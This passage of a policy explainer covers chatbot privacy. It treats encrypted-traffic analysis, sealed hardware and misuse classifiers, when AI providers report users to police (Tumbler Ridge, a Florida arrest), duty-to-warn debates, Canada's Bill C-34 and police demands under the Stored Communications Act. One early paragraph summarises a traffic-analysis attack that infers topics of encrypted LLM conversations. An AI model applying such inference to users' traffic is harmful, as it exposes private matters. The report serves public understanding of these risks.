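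Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted encrypted conversations into six categories with 76.7% accuracy, against about 17% for random guessing. They ran ten small public models on their own server, and most of the categories were kinds of task, such as summarising and writing code. The result is weak evidence of whether someone observing ordinary ChatGPT traffic could detect a question about leaving a husband.

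Microsoft advises worried users to avoid sensitive subjects on networks they don't trust, or to use a VPN, which sends their traffic through another company's server. A service can also send its whole answer at once. This removes much of the traffic pattern, but the user sees nothing until the model finishes writing.

### Why providers do not compute on encrypted text

In principle, a provider could avoid sealed hardware by using homomorphic encryption, which would let it run its model on text that stays encrypted throughout. The server calculates with encrypted numbers, and the user decrypts the result, which matches what the server would have got from the original numbers.

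Running a model on encrypted data is slow. Each encrypted number takes up far more space than the original, and each calculation adds a little random error, which the server has to clear regularly with further slow calculations. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion basic operations for every word or part of a word it writes. If encryption made each operation 1,000 times slower (a purely illustrative figure), a five-second answer would take about 83 minutes. Apple, Google and Meta all decrypt the prompt inside sealed hardware instead.

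### What happens when the police ask

A provider cannot hand over a conversation it never held. Google has already shown how much this can change in practice, with location data.

For years, phones with Google's Location History turned on sent a record of their movements to the company's servers. Police could use a geofence warrant to demand a list of the devices that had been at a particular place and time, such as the street outside a bank during a robbery. Google did not know whose phones would match, so it had to search all its location records.

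In December 2023, Google announced that it would keep location history on users' phones. It also shortened the default storage period for new users from 18 months to three, and said it would encrypt online backups so that Google could not read them. Once a user's history had moved to their phone, Google had no readable copy to search. The change removed the main source of data for geofence warrants while courts were still considering whether those warrants were constitutional.

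Police can still trace people's movements after the change. If they have a suspect, they can get a warrant for that person's phone. They can also ask a mobile carrier which phones were connected to a nearby tower, or ask the companies behind other apps for location data. But they have largely lost the ability to ask one company to search everyone's location history for an unknown person. This protects bystanders, but it also helps a robber who left no other trace.

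Private AI designs should have a similar effect. If the police served Meta with a warrant for the woman's Incognito Chat, Meta could give them her WhatsApp account details but should have no transcript. It also couldn't search users' Incognito Chats to find out who had asked a certain question. The police would have to look for a copy of her chat on her phone or on the phone of someone she had shown it to.

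Attestation also makes it harder to change policy secretly. If a court ordered Meta to start saving one person's chats, Meta would need different software, which would have a different measurement. Phones would not connect unless the new version appeared in the log, where researchers could find it. But the design cannot stop a government from banning the feature or requiring a company to weaken it openly for everyone.

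### Whether these designs blind misuse monitoring

If a provider cannot read a conversation, its staff cannot notice that someone is planning an attack. Critics can fairly object that such a service protects that person as well as a frightened wife.

The usual reply is that software can check a conversation without showing it to anyone. A classifier can run on the phone or inside the sealed area and block a dangerous answer. Meta's white paper lists rules and thresholds for such checks. NCC Group's review of Google's system covered its "AI Safety Modules", and its separate review of WhatsApp's message summaries (NCC Group, 2025) covered "Output Guard" models. Meta also tries to hide the size of the traffic to its classifiers, because the size might reveal their results.

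A sealed classifier can block a request for bomb-making instructions, but it will miss an attack split across several conversations if the server keeps no record. Businesses can run checks on records they store themselves, but most individuals have no security team to receive an alert. A phone could keep a record of refused requests, though a determined attacker could switch phones or run a public model with the checks removed.

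A company could also program the sealed area to alert the company to any chat that a classifier scored above some threshold. Attestation would let researchers see that this program existed. But most alarms about rare harms are likely to be false, so the design would expose many innocent people to catch a few dangerous ones, and users could no longer count on a conversation staying sealed.

How much monitoring a service gives up should depend on what its model can do. Summarising a family's unread messages is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so little safety is lost if the provider can't read those conversations. Giving up monitoring is harder to justify for a model that can find weaknesses in a company's network, which is why Anthropic wanted a record of requests to do that.

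If the woman typed "Some nights I want to kill him" into a sealed service, a classifier could show her a crisis line without a stranger reading about her marriage. But a man who had just bought a gun could type the same sentence and get the same response, and the provider would have nothing to report to the police.

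## When a provider reports a user on its own initiative

On an ordinary chatbot service, the provider can read a frightened woman's message or a gun buyer's, and it can report either to the police. A report that the provider makes on its own initiative is called a referral. US law leaves most referrals to the company's judgement, so the same message might lead to a police visit for one user and only a ban for another.

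### When US law permits a referral

The Stored Communications Act forbids companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from revealing the content of users' messages, with some exceptions. The exceptions most relevant to chatbots concern emergencies, consent and the provider's own protection.

Under the emergency exception, a provider may give content to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The belief doesn't have to be correct. The violence also doesn't have to be minutes away, because Congress dropped the word "immediate" from the exception in 2002. The provider may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency. If OpenAI decided that "Some nights I want to kill him" was an emergency, it could send the police that message and the surrounding conversation, but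 not the woman's questions about her taxes. The police can also ask a provider to use this exception.

A provider may also disclose content with the user's consent. OpenAI states in its terms that it may share users' data with authorities, so it could argue that anyone who accepted those terms consented to a referral. It is unclear how far a court would accept that argument, since few users read the terms.

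The third exception lets a provider disclose content when it needs to protect its own "rights or property". That plainly covers someone breaking into the provider's systems. A threat to shoot its employees fits that wording less well, but would usually count as an emergency.

The emergency exception does not clearly cover sending a user's messages to foreign police, such as a Canadian's to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), because the Act defines a government body as a US federal, state or local one. An American company might rely on the user's consent, or ask the FBI to pass the messages on. The Act does let the company give non-content data to anyone except a US government body, so it could at least tell the RCMP who the account holder is.

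It is also uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots at all. Congress wrote it in 1986 for companies that carried messages between people or stored and processed data for customers. A chatbot user writes to the company's own software, and a company that trains models on the text does more than store and process it for the customer. If the Act does not cover chatbots, its ban on disclosure would not protect their users, who would have to rely on the provider's promises and other privacy laws.

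### Where the law requires a report

American providers have no general duty to report a planned murder, but a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. A large provider that knowingly fails to do so faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time. The law does not require providers to look for such material, although OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

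Canada's federal privacy law resembles the US emergency exception. Companies "may", but need not, disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm or that someone will break the law, according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. Unlike the US exception, Canada's emergency provision requires a company that uses it to tell the person concerned in writing, without delay, if that person is alive.

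The EU goes further in Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Suspicion is enough, even of a crime that has not happened yet. Like the American child abuse law, the Act imposes no general duty to search for such information.

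A hosting service stores information at a user's request. Saved chats seem to fit that description, but the model's answers did not come from the user, and how far the rule applies to a private conversation with a chatbot is unsettled. If it does apply, OpenAI would have less discretion over whether to report a user in Lyon than one in Ohio.

### Why a company's own search needs no warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits government searches. The Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) that it does not cover a search by private individuals, even a wrongful one. Anthropic's reviewers can therefore open a flagged chat without a warrant.

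The police then need no warrant to look at what the company has already seen. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look at the same contents without a warrant, because the employees had already exposed them. To search further than the company did, the police generally need a warrant or another exception to the warrant requirement.

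Suppose a provider's reviewer reads two threatening messages but sends the police a year of the user's chats. A detective could read those two messages without a warrant, but would probably need one to read the rest if the Constitution protects chat logs, which is still in dispute.

Courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open something that only software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had used hashes to match four email attachments to known abuse images, but no employee had opened them. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the police needed a warrant to view them. Two other appeals courts had reached the opposite result in similar cases. The police would have a weaker case for opening a chat that a classifier had flagged for violence and no employee had read, because a classifier's score is a guess and lacks the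 near certainty of a hash match.

A company's search can count as a government search. Courts generally look at whether the government encouraged or directed it, and whether the company was trying to help the police or had its own reasons. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out, partly because federal rules had encouraged them.

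If Congress ordered AI companies to scan chats for violent plans, a defendant could argue that the scan was a government search without a warrant and ask the judge to exclude any evidence it produced. A duty to report what the company already knows carries less of this risk, which is one reason the child abuse law doesn't require scanning.

### The standards companies set for themselves

US and Canadian law mostly leave the decision to report a user to providers, so much depends on their internal standards. OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in 2025 because it had found no "credible or imminent planning", as Global News reported. In a February 2026 letter to Canadian ministers, the company wrote of "imminent and credible risk". The difference between "or" and "and" could decide a case, because a detailed plan for an attack next spring is credible but not imminent and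 would meet only the first standard.

The same letter described a looser rule, under which OpenAI may refer a user who has not mentioned the target, means or timing of an attack if there may still be a risk of imminent violence.

Anthropic has published two standards for disclosing user data. Its privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Its policy on government requests has a narrower exception for "an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). A threat to burn down an empty warehouse could meet the first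 standard but not the second. It also wouldn't fit the emergency exception in US law, which covers only danger to people.

| Rule or policy | Is a report required? | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act, emergency exception | No | Good-faith belief that danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay |
| US child abuse reporting law | Yes | Knowledge of apparent abuse material |
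| Canadian privacy law | No | Belief that there is a risk of significant harm or that someone will break the law |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for hosting services | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety |
| OpenAI in June 2025 | Company's choice | "Credible or imminent planning" of violence |
| OpenAI in February 2026 | Company's choice | Possible risk of imminent violence, even with no stated target, means or timing |
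| Anthropic's privacy policy | Company's choice | "Reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property |
| Anthropic's government requests policy | Company's choice | Emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death |

In a critical blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) points out that Anthropic's policies do not explain who decides whether to report a user, how quickly they decide, what threshold they apply, or what happens to flagged conversations that the company decides not to report.

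Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this secret, since a precise threshold would show a would-be attacker what to avoid typing. But OpenAI and Anthropic could publish other details that would hardly help an attacker: how senior the person who approves a referral must be, how long a decision usually takes, how much of the chat log they send, and how many reports led the police to a real danger.

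### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse systems identified the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her posts over several days described scenarios involving gun violence, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by Q107. Some employees were alarmed and debated whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" but did not contact the RCMP.

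On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life. She also wounded 25 people.

OpenAI officials met a British Columbia government representative the next day to discuss opening a Canadian office, as arranged weeks earlier. According to the province, the officials did not mention that the company might have evidence about the shooting. A day later, OpenAI asked the province for the RCMP's contact details.

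OpenAI later also gave the police the shooter's second account, which she had opened despite the ban. The ban had caused OpenAI to lose track of a user it considered dangerous, without stopping her from using the service. A ban without a referral may therefore be the worst option when the company believes a user may be violent.

The Canadian government summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa in late February, and ministers left the meeting "disappointed". In a letter afterward, the company said it would refer the account if it discovered it today. It also promised to give Canadian police a direct point of contact and to work further with the government on its referral criteria.

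OpenAI told the ministers that it had loosened its standard "several months ago", but did not answer when Global News asked for the date. If OpenAI changed the rule in late 2025, it could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence and might have found this one before the attack.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the commitments "cold comfort" and argued that companies should not set their own reporting thresholds. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

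Teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI in California on September 2, accusing it of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI leaving mediation.

British Columbia filed its own suit later that month. It alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that allegation. If it is true, the monitoring and human review both worked, and the failure was leadership's decision to overrule the people who had read the chats.

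OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where most witnesses and records are. It had also refused to give the province the shooter's chats. In early December a California judge ordered the chats made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The chats should help outsiders judge whether it was reasonable to say the reviewers saw nothing "credible or imminent", or whether OpenAI misapplied its own standard.

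### The Florida arrest and other referrals

At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that it was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun.

The arrest report describes Anthropic's system as monitoring for key phrases and potentially threatening content, which is probably a simplified account of its classifiers. The system sent the messages to a human review team because of their severity, and the team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. She later told investigators that she used AI like a diary.

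On September 30, prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats. The offence is a second-degree felony, punishable by up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant enters a plea, for November 2. No plea or verdict appears to have become public by early December.

The diary remark could matter to her defence. The Florida law covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Her lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine and didn't expect anyone to read the message. Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic's policies mention human review and a person did read it. Nothing in the published account suggests she sent the threat to the sheriff's office, so the deputies learned of it only because Anthropic passed it on.

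Anthropic had made another report a few weeks earlier. Brinsa, relying on the *San Francisco Standard*, describes a user who told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the newspaper he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him as of September 4.

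A spokesperson said that Anthropic's safeguards had worked "as intended". That is hard to accept without knowing when a person first read the message. If a reviewer saw it on Friday, waiting more than three days to report it fits poorly with an emergency that requires disclosure "without delay". If nobody opened it until Tuesday morning, the reviewer decided quickly, but only after the message had waited days for review.

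Few of the more than 200 referrals that OpenAI made in the third quarter appear to have reached the news.

In both Anthropic cases, software scored the messages, and Anthropic staff read them, decided to make a report and contacted the police. Claude, the model the users were talking to, did not make the report. Users therefore can't tell from Claude's replies whether someone will report them. Even if Claude agrees to keep a user's secret, the reviewers can still report the user.

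### Should providers have a duty to warn?

People who want to make referrals compulsory often compare AI companies with therapists. The comparison comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go when he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, and two months later he killed her.

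American law generally does not require one person to protect another from a third person. The court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. It held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed the rule by statute, making a therapist liable only if the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

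Extending this to AI providers first requires showing that a provider's relationship with a user is similar enough to a therapist's relationship with a patient. People confide in chatbots, sometimes more than in a therapist, and the provider controls whether the conversation continues. But the user has not asked OpenAI's staff for treatment, and nobody there has agreed to assess or care for the user. A therapist also has perhaps a few dozen patients, while a large provider has hundreds of millions of users, and no person reads most of their chats.

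This objection is persuasive for chats that no employee has read. It is much weaker once a trained reviewer has read several days of messages about shooting people and decided that the user is too dangerous to keep as a customer. The company then has the kind of specific knowledge about a person that made silence look wrong in *Tarasoff*, even though it may not have a clinical relationship with the user.

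The argument also depends on providers being able to tell who is dangerous. In *Tarasoff*, a psychiatrists' association told the court that even therapists cannot reliably predict violence. The court answered that it expected only reasonable professional skill, not perfect prediction, and that the psychologist in the case had predicted the danger.

AI companies have no comparable professional standard for a court to apply. A therapist can ask a follow-up question, notice how the patient looks and call a relative, while a reviewer has only text and may not know whether it is part of a novel. But the reviewer may have months of candid writing that no therapist would see. Because these harms are so rare, most alarms would still be false even if reviewers were considerably more accurate than those in the earlier calculation.

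A duty to report makes sense only if reports prevent more harm than they cause. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It might have, but the police would have needed to find the teenager, take the report seriously and have lawful grounds to act eight months before the attack. OpenAI mentions local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation in its motion to dismiss, which suggests it may blame other institutions if the case goes ahead.

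Reports can also harm people who are not dangerous. Armed officers arriving at a home can frighten or injure someone who was only venting. Sharon Bauer, a Toronto privacy lawyer quoted by Q107, thinks a reporting threshold below "imminent" would stigmatise people and create false positives, while one that is too high would miss real threats.

Making companies liable for failing to report users would push them to report too many people. Suppose a company expects to pay $20 million if it fails to report a user who then attacks someone, and each report costs it $2,000 in staff time. It would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack (2,000 ÷ 20,000,000). At that threshold, 9,999 of every 10,000 reports would concern someone who would not have attacked anyone. If the company also had to pay $100,000 in compensation for each mistaken report, the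 break-even chance would rise to about 1 in 200. These figures are invented, but any law that penalises failures to report and not mistaken reports creates the same incentive.

The woman with the violent husband shows another problem with copying the therapist's rule. She has identified a person she sometimes wants to kill, which the Tumbler Ridge shooter may never have done, so California's version of the duty could apply more easily to her than to the shooter. A provider following it would try to warn the possible victim, which in her case would mean telling an abusive man what his wife had been writing about him.

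A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It could apply only after a trained person has read the conversation and concluded that it contains a serious and credible threat, and it could require a report to the police rather than to the supposed victim. The company would have to record its reasons whether or not it made a report, so that a court or regulator could check them. Bauer wants to know whether OpenAI did this in 2025. If the reviewers recommended a referral, as the province alleges, such a duty might well have covered Tumbler Ridge without requiring a report about every angry sentence.

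Companies might respond by reading fewer chats, to avoid acquiring the knowledge that triggers the duty. A court might limit this by asking what a reasonable provider would have noticed, but that would again push companies to scan everything.

### The Florida State University lawsuits

A federal court in Florida is already considering whether OpenAI had a duty to warn in a case where its knowledge is much less clear. A woman suing the company alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

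In what appears to be the same case, a widow has replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026) reports that a survivor filed another federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

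The Florida suits rely heavily on what ChatGPT told the shooter. A court could find that OpenAI sold a defective product without finding that it should have called the police, or the reverse. The duty-to-warn claim is harder to make in Florida than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI admits that it found and banned the account. A ruling for OpenAI in Florida would therefore be weak evidence of how a court would treat a company whose staff had read the threats.

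### Proposed reporting laws

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. If a chatbot user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available right then. The law firm DLA Piper writes in *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) that this is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge.

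The bill doesn't itself require companies to tell the police. Under section 17 of the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a new regulator would have to issue guidelines on when a service "should notify" the RCMP, what information it should provide and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. That is a low threshold, because it requires only reasonable suspicion of a risk, while OpenAI's old standard required evidence of planning. If the regulator recommended a report in every case that met the bill's threshold, the RCMP would probably receive a great many conversations like the frightened woman's.

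Under another section, companies would not have to search proactively for harmful content. The bill's exemption for private messaging on social media does not mention chatbot services, even though most people would consider a chat with Claude at least as private as a message to a friend.

Companies that break the new rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that vague duties and penalties this large would push AI companies, as intermediaries between their users and the police, to do more than the law requires. Guidelines that only recommend referrals may reduce that pressure, but a cautious company might treat "should" as "must", particularly if a court could later use the guidelines to decide whether it had been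 negligent.

British Columbia has the opposite complaint. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

Bill C-34 was not yet law on October 19, when the justice minister tabled a statement on how it might affect constitutional rights, including the right against unreasonable searches (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). DLA Piper expects that the rules could take years to take effect even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, because the regulator would first have to be set up and much of the detail would come in later regulations.

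Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry professor at McGill University, has suggested a California law as a model for Canada. According to Q107, the law requires large AI companies to report potentially "catastrophic" uses of their systems to the state, and defines a catastrophe as at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and wounded 25, so an attack on that scale would fall below the threshold.

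## When governments demand user data

A provider that decides not to report a user may still have to give that user's chats to the police. Suppose the woman typed "Some nights I want to kill him" into ChatGPT on March 1, 2026, and OpenAI did not report it to the authorities. On March 20 someone stabs her husband, who survives but did not see the attacker. The woman's sister tells a detective that the woman had confided in ChatGPT. The Stored Communications Act largely determines which legal process the detective must use to get her records from OpenAI.

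### What the Act requires for each kind of data

The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as an email host does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as a cloud storage company does. A single company can provide both services, for different data.

For each kind of data, the table shows the least demanding legal process that the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* allows, assuming the Act covers ChatGPT.

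| Kind of data | Least demanding process | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account records | Subpoena | Her name, login times, internet addresses and card number |
| Other non-content records | Court order | Probably how many messages she sent each day |
| Content that an electronic communication service has stored for 180 days or less | Search warrant | Her message, until August 28 |
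| Older content, and content held by a remote computing service | Subpoena or court order, if the government notifies the user; otherwise a warrant | Her message, from August 29 |

The 180-day limit dates from when people dialled up, downloaded their messages and kept them on their own computers. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, point out that on some readings of the Act, the warrant requirement also ends once the user has accessed the content. A chatbot user reads each answer as it appears, so on those readings the Act would require a warrant for hardly any chats.

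Large technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant for content of any age since 2010, when a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution protects stored email. Pell and Salgado, both former federal prosecutors, want Congress to write a single warrant rule into the Act.

They also want courts to be able to exclude evidence that the government obtained in breach of the Act. The Act has no such rule now. If the detective used a subpoena to get the woman's chats when the Act required a warrant, prosecutors could still use the chats unless the Constitution also required a warrant.

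### Does the Act cover chatbots?

All of this assumes that a chatbot company is one of the Act's two kinds of provider and that a chat is a "communication". The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argues that both are true in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. She notes that courts have treated the data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also counted search queries and text entered in web forms as contents of communications, and a prompt resembles both. She considers the model's answer content as well, because it conveys the substance of the exchange.

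Pell and Salgado reach the same conclusion from the Act's history. They write that information can be an electronic communication "even if there is no second party or communicant" (quoted in Pfefferkorn, 2026, *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*). Congress knew in 1986 that people would send data to a computer for their own storage or processing, and a prompt is data that someone sends for processing.

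Federal investigators seem to agree. When a Homeland Security agent in Maine applied for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, he cited the Act's disclosure rules. The FBI also used a warrant to get a stalking suspect's prompts from xAI, after agents had searched the suspect's home, heard the suspect admit to using AI, and found searches for Grok in a laptop's browser history. Pfefferkorn warns against reading too much into the Maine application, since the agent may have reused a template written for email. Investigators who doubt they need a warrant may also get one anyway, because it makes the evidence harder to challenge.

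The Act's protection is most doubtful when a company does more with a chat than store and process it. The Act protects content at a remote computing service only if the provider holds it "solely" for storage and processing and is not permitted to access it to provide other services. A court that read this strictly could decide that users who left training on had given up the protection, or that no users had it, since they cannot turn off misuse monitoring.

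A California appeals court used similar reasoning about Snap and Meta in July 2024. Pell and Salgado (2024) criticised the ruling in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* for upsetting decades of settled understanding. The state's Supreme Court later agreed to review the ruling.

A chatbot company might avoid this problem by qualifying as an electronic communication service, because the "solely" condition applies only to remote computing services. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* suggests that chat platforms may be both, since they transmit prompts and answers over the internet and then store them in a chat history. Lawyers on a 2026 conference panel, summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, agreed that many chatbots probably fit both definitions, but accepted that the Act's outdated wording could lead a court to disagree.

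If a court decided that the Act does not cover chatbots, the detective could try to get the woman's whole conversation with an ordinary subpoena. The woman would then have to rely on the Constitution or on OpenAI's willingness to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether the Constitution protects chat histories. As of early December, no court appears to have issued a binding decision on whether the Act covers chatbots.

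### A request to OpenAI, step by step

OpenAI's policy on government requests took effect on January 1 (OpenAI, 2026). The detective would probably start with a preservation request, which orders the company to keep a copy of existing records while the police seek legal process. The Act requires providers to comply on request, so the detective can do this without a judge's approval or any evidence against the woman.

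If a detective asks OpenAI on March 22 to preserve the records of a woman's chat, OpenAI keeps them for 90 days, until June 20. One renewal extends this to September 18. If she deletes the chat on April 1, it disappears from her history, but the preserved copy remains. OpenAI may tell her about the request "when circumstances warrant", so she might not know that the copy exists.

The detective then sends a subpoena through OpenAI's online portal. The subpoena must identify the account unambiguously, list the records the police want and state the period they cover. The woman's email address would be enough to identify her account, but her name alone probably would not. OpenAI can provide non-content data such as her name, email address and payment history. The detective might also be able to infer from her login records whether she was at home on the night of the stabbing.

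The detective needs a warrant to get the conversation itself, and what her sister said might help establish probable cause. If the warrant covers March 1 to March 20, OpenAI should leave out a conversation from January. But OpenAI's policy does not mention saved memories, so a memory updated in March might still reveal what she wrote in January.

OpenAI tells users about a government demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice. It may also skip notice in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency or a hijacked account. Users who receive notice could hire a lawyer and ask a court to block or narrow the demand. The policy does not specify how many days they would have.

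OpenAI could also object on her behalf. But the Act protects a provider from lawsuits when it discloses data in accordance with a warrant, court order or subpoena, so obeying is usually safer and cheaper than objecting. The company's main reason to resist an excessive demand is that its users might leave if it didn't.

Police who ask for an emergency disclosure must describe the danger, explain why there is no time to get a warrant, and show how the data would help prevent the harm. The stabbing alone would be a weak basis for such a request, because it has already happened. The detective would have a better case if the husband were missing and possibly still alive.

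### How other providers' policies differ

OpenAI states that it discloses content to US police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Microsoft has the same rule. Google also requires a warrant for content under its general policy on government requests, which is not specific to Gemini. It normally emails users before disclosing their data.

Anthropic promises only that it will require "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or a warrant, and does not state which of the two it requires before disclosing a conversation. In its reports on government requests, however, it gives a search warrant as its example of how US authorities can demand content. Anthropic notifies users of requests for their data unless it believes the law forbids it, with exceptions for emergencies and for children at risk.

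xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI on its page for police, requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". That page does not mention notice to users, preservation or emergencies. X's *Guidelines for law enforcement* are clearer about the social network that Elon Musk also controls, and require a search warrant for the contents of communications.

SpaceXSI's wording leaves open whether it would hand over chats in response to a subpoena. "Appropriate" could mean a warrant when the police want content, and the FBI did get a warrant in the stalking case. But a firm public rule lets the police know in advance which legal document they need, and makes it harder for a company to quietly lower its standard later.

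When an agency wants data about one of Anthropic's business or API customers, Anthropic generally sends it to the customer first. So if the woman had used the legal aid charity's assistant, the police might have to approach the charity, which would at least know about the demand and could call its lawyers. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) describes a proposal by the lawyer Jennifer Daskal to require this approach by law, with exceptions for cases such as when the organisation is itself a suspect. Daskal notes that the Justice Department's written policy already follows this approach.

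### Secrecy orders

Users depend on the provider to tell them about a demand. The Act does not require the government to notify a user when it obtains non-content records or when it uses a warrant to get content from a remote computing service.

The government can also stop the provider from telling the user. Under the Act, a judge can order a provider to keep a demand secret if there is reason to believe that telling the user would put someone in danger, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. The Act sets no maximum length for these orders. The detective might get such an order by arguing that the woman would wipe her phone.

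When a secrecy order expires, OpenAI tells the user what it disclosed. Meta does the same, according to its *Information for law enforcement authorities*, and advises police who don't want the user notified to get a court order. Notice at that point lets the user challenge the use of their chats at trial, but it cannot stop the police from reading them.

Secrecy orders matter most when a chat contains something the police have no right to see. Suppose a user pasted a letter from her divorce lawyer into ChatGPT and asked what it meant. She might have a good argument that the letter was still privileged, but she could not make it while a secrecy order kept her from knowing about the search. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) proposes letting customers name an independent third party in advance. With a court's approval, the provider could tell this "data proxy" about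 the demand, and the proxy could defend the customer's rights without alerting the customer.

That would help a company that can afford a proxy. It would probably do little for someone on a free account, unless a public body or charity offered the service.

### National-security demands

US intelligence agencies have separate powers. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand limited information about a user's identity without a judge's approval. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the government to demand content as well. Section 702 of FISA lets it collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target.

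A user in Lyon is therefore easier to target under section 702 than one in Ohio. But the government also collects messages between Americans and foreign targets, and FBI agents have searched the collected data for Americans' communications without a warrant. In April 2026 Congress had days left to renew section 702. The court that oversees the programme had already renewed its approval, so collection could continue until March 2027 even if Congress let the law expire.

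*The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) explains that the Act's two definitions of a provider also help determine which companies come under section 702. A ruling that OpenAI fits those definitions would therefore strengthen its users' protection against the police, but also the case that intelligence agencies can make demands of the company.

### How many requests providers receive

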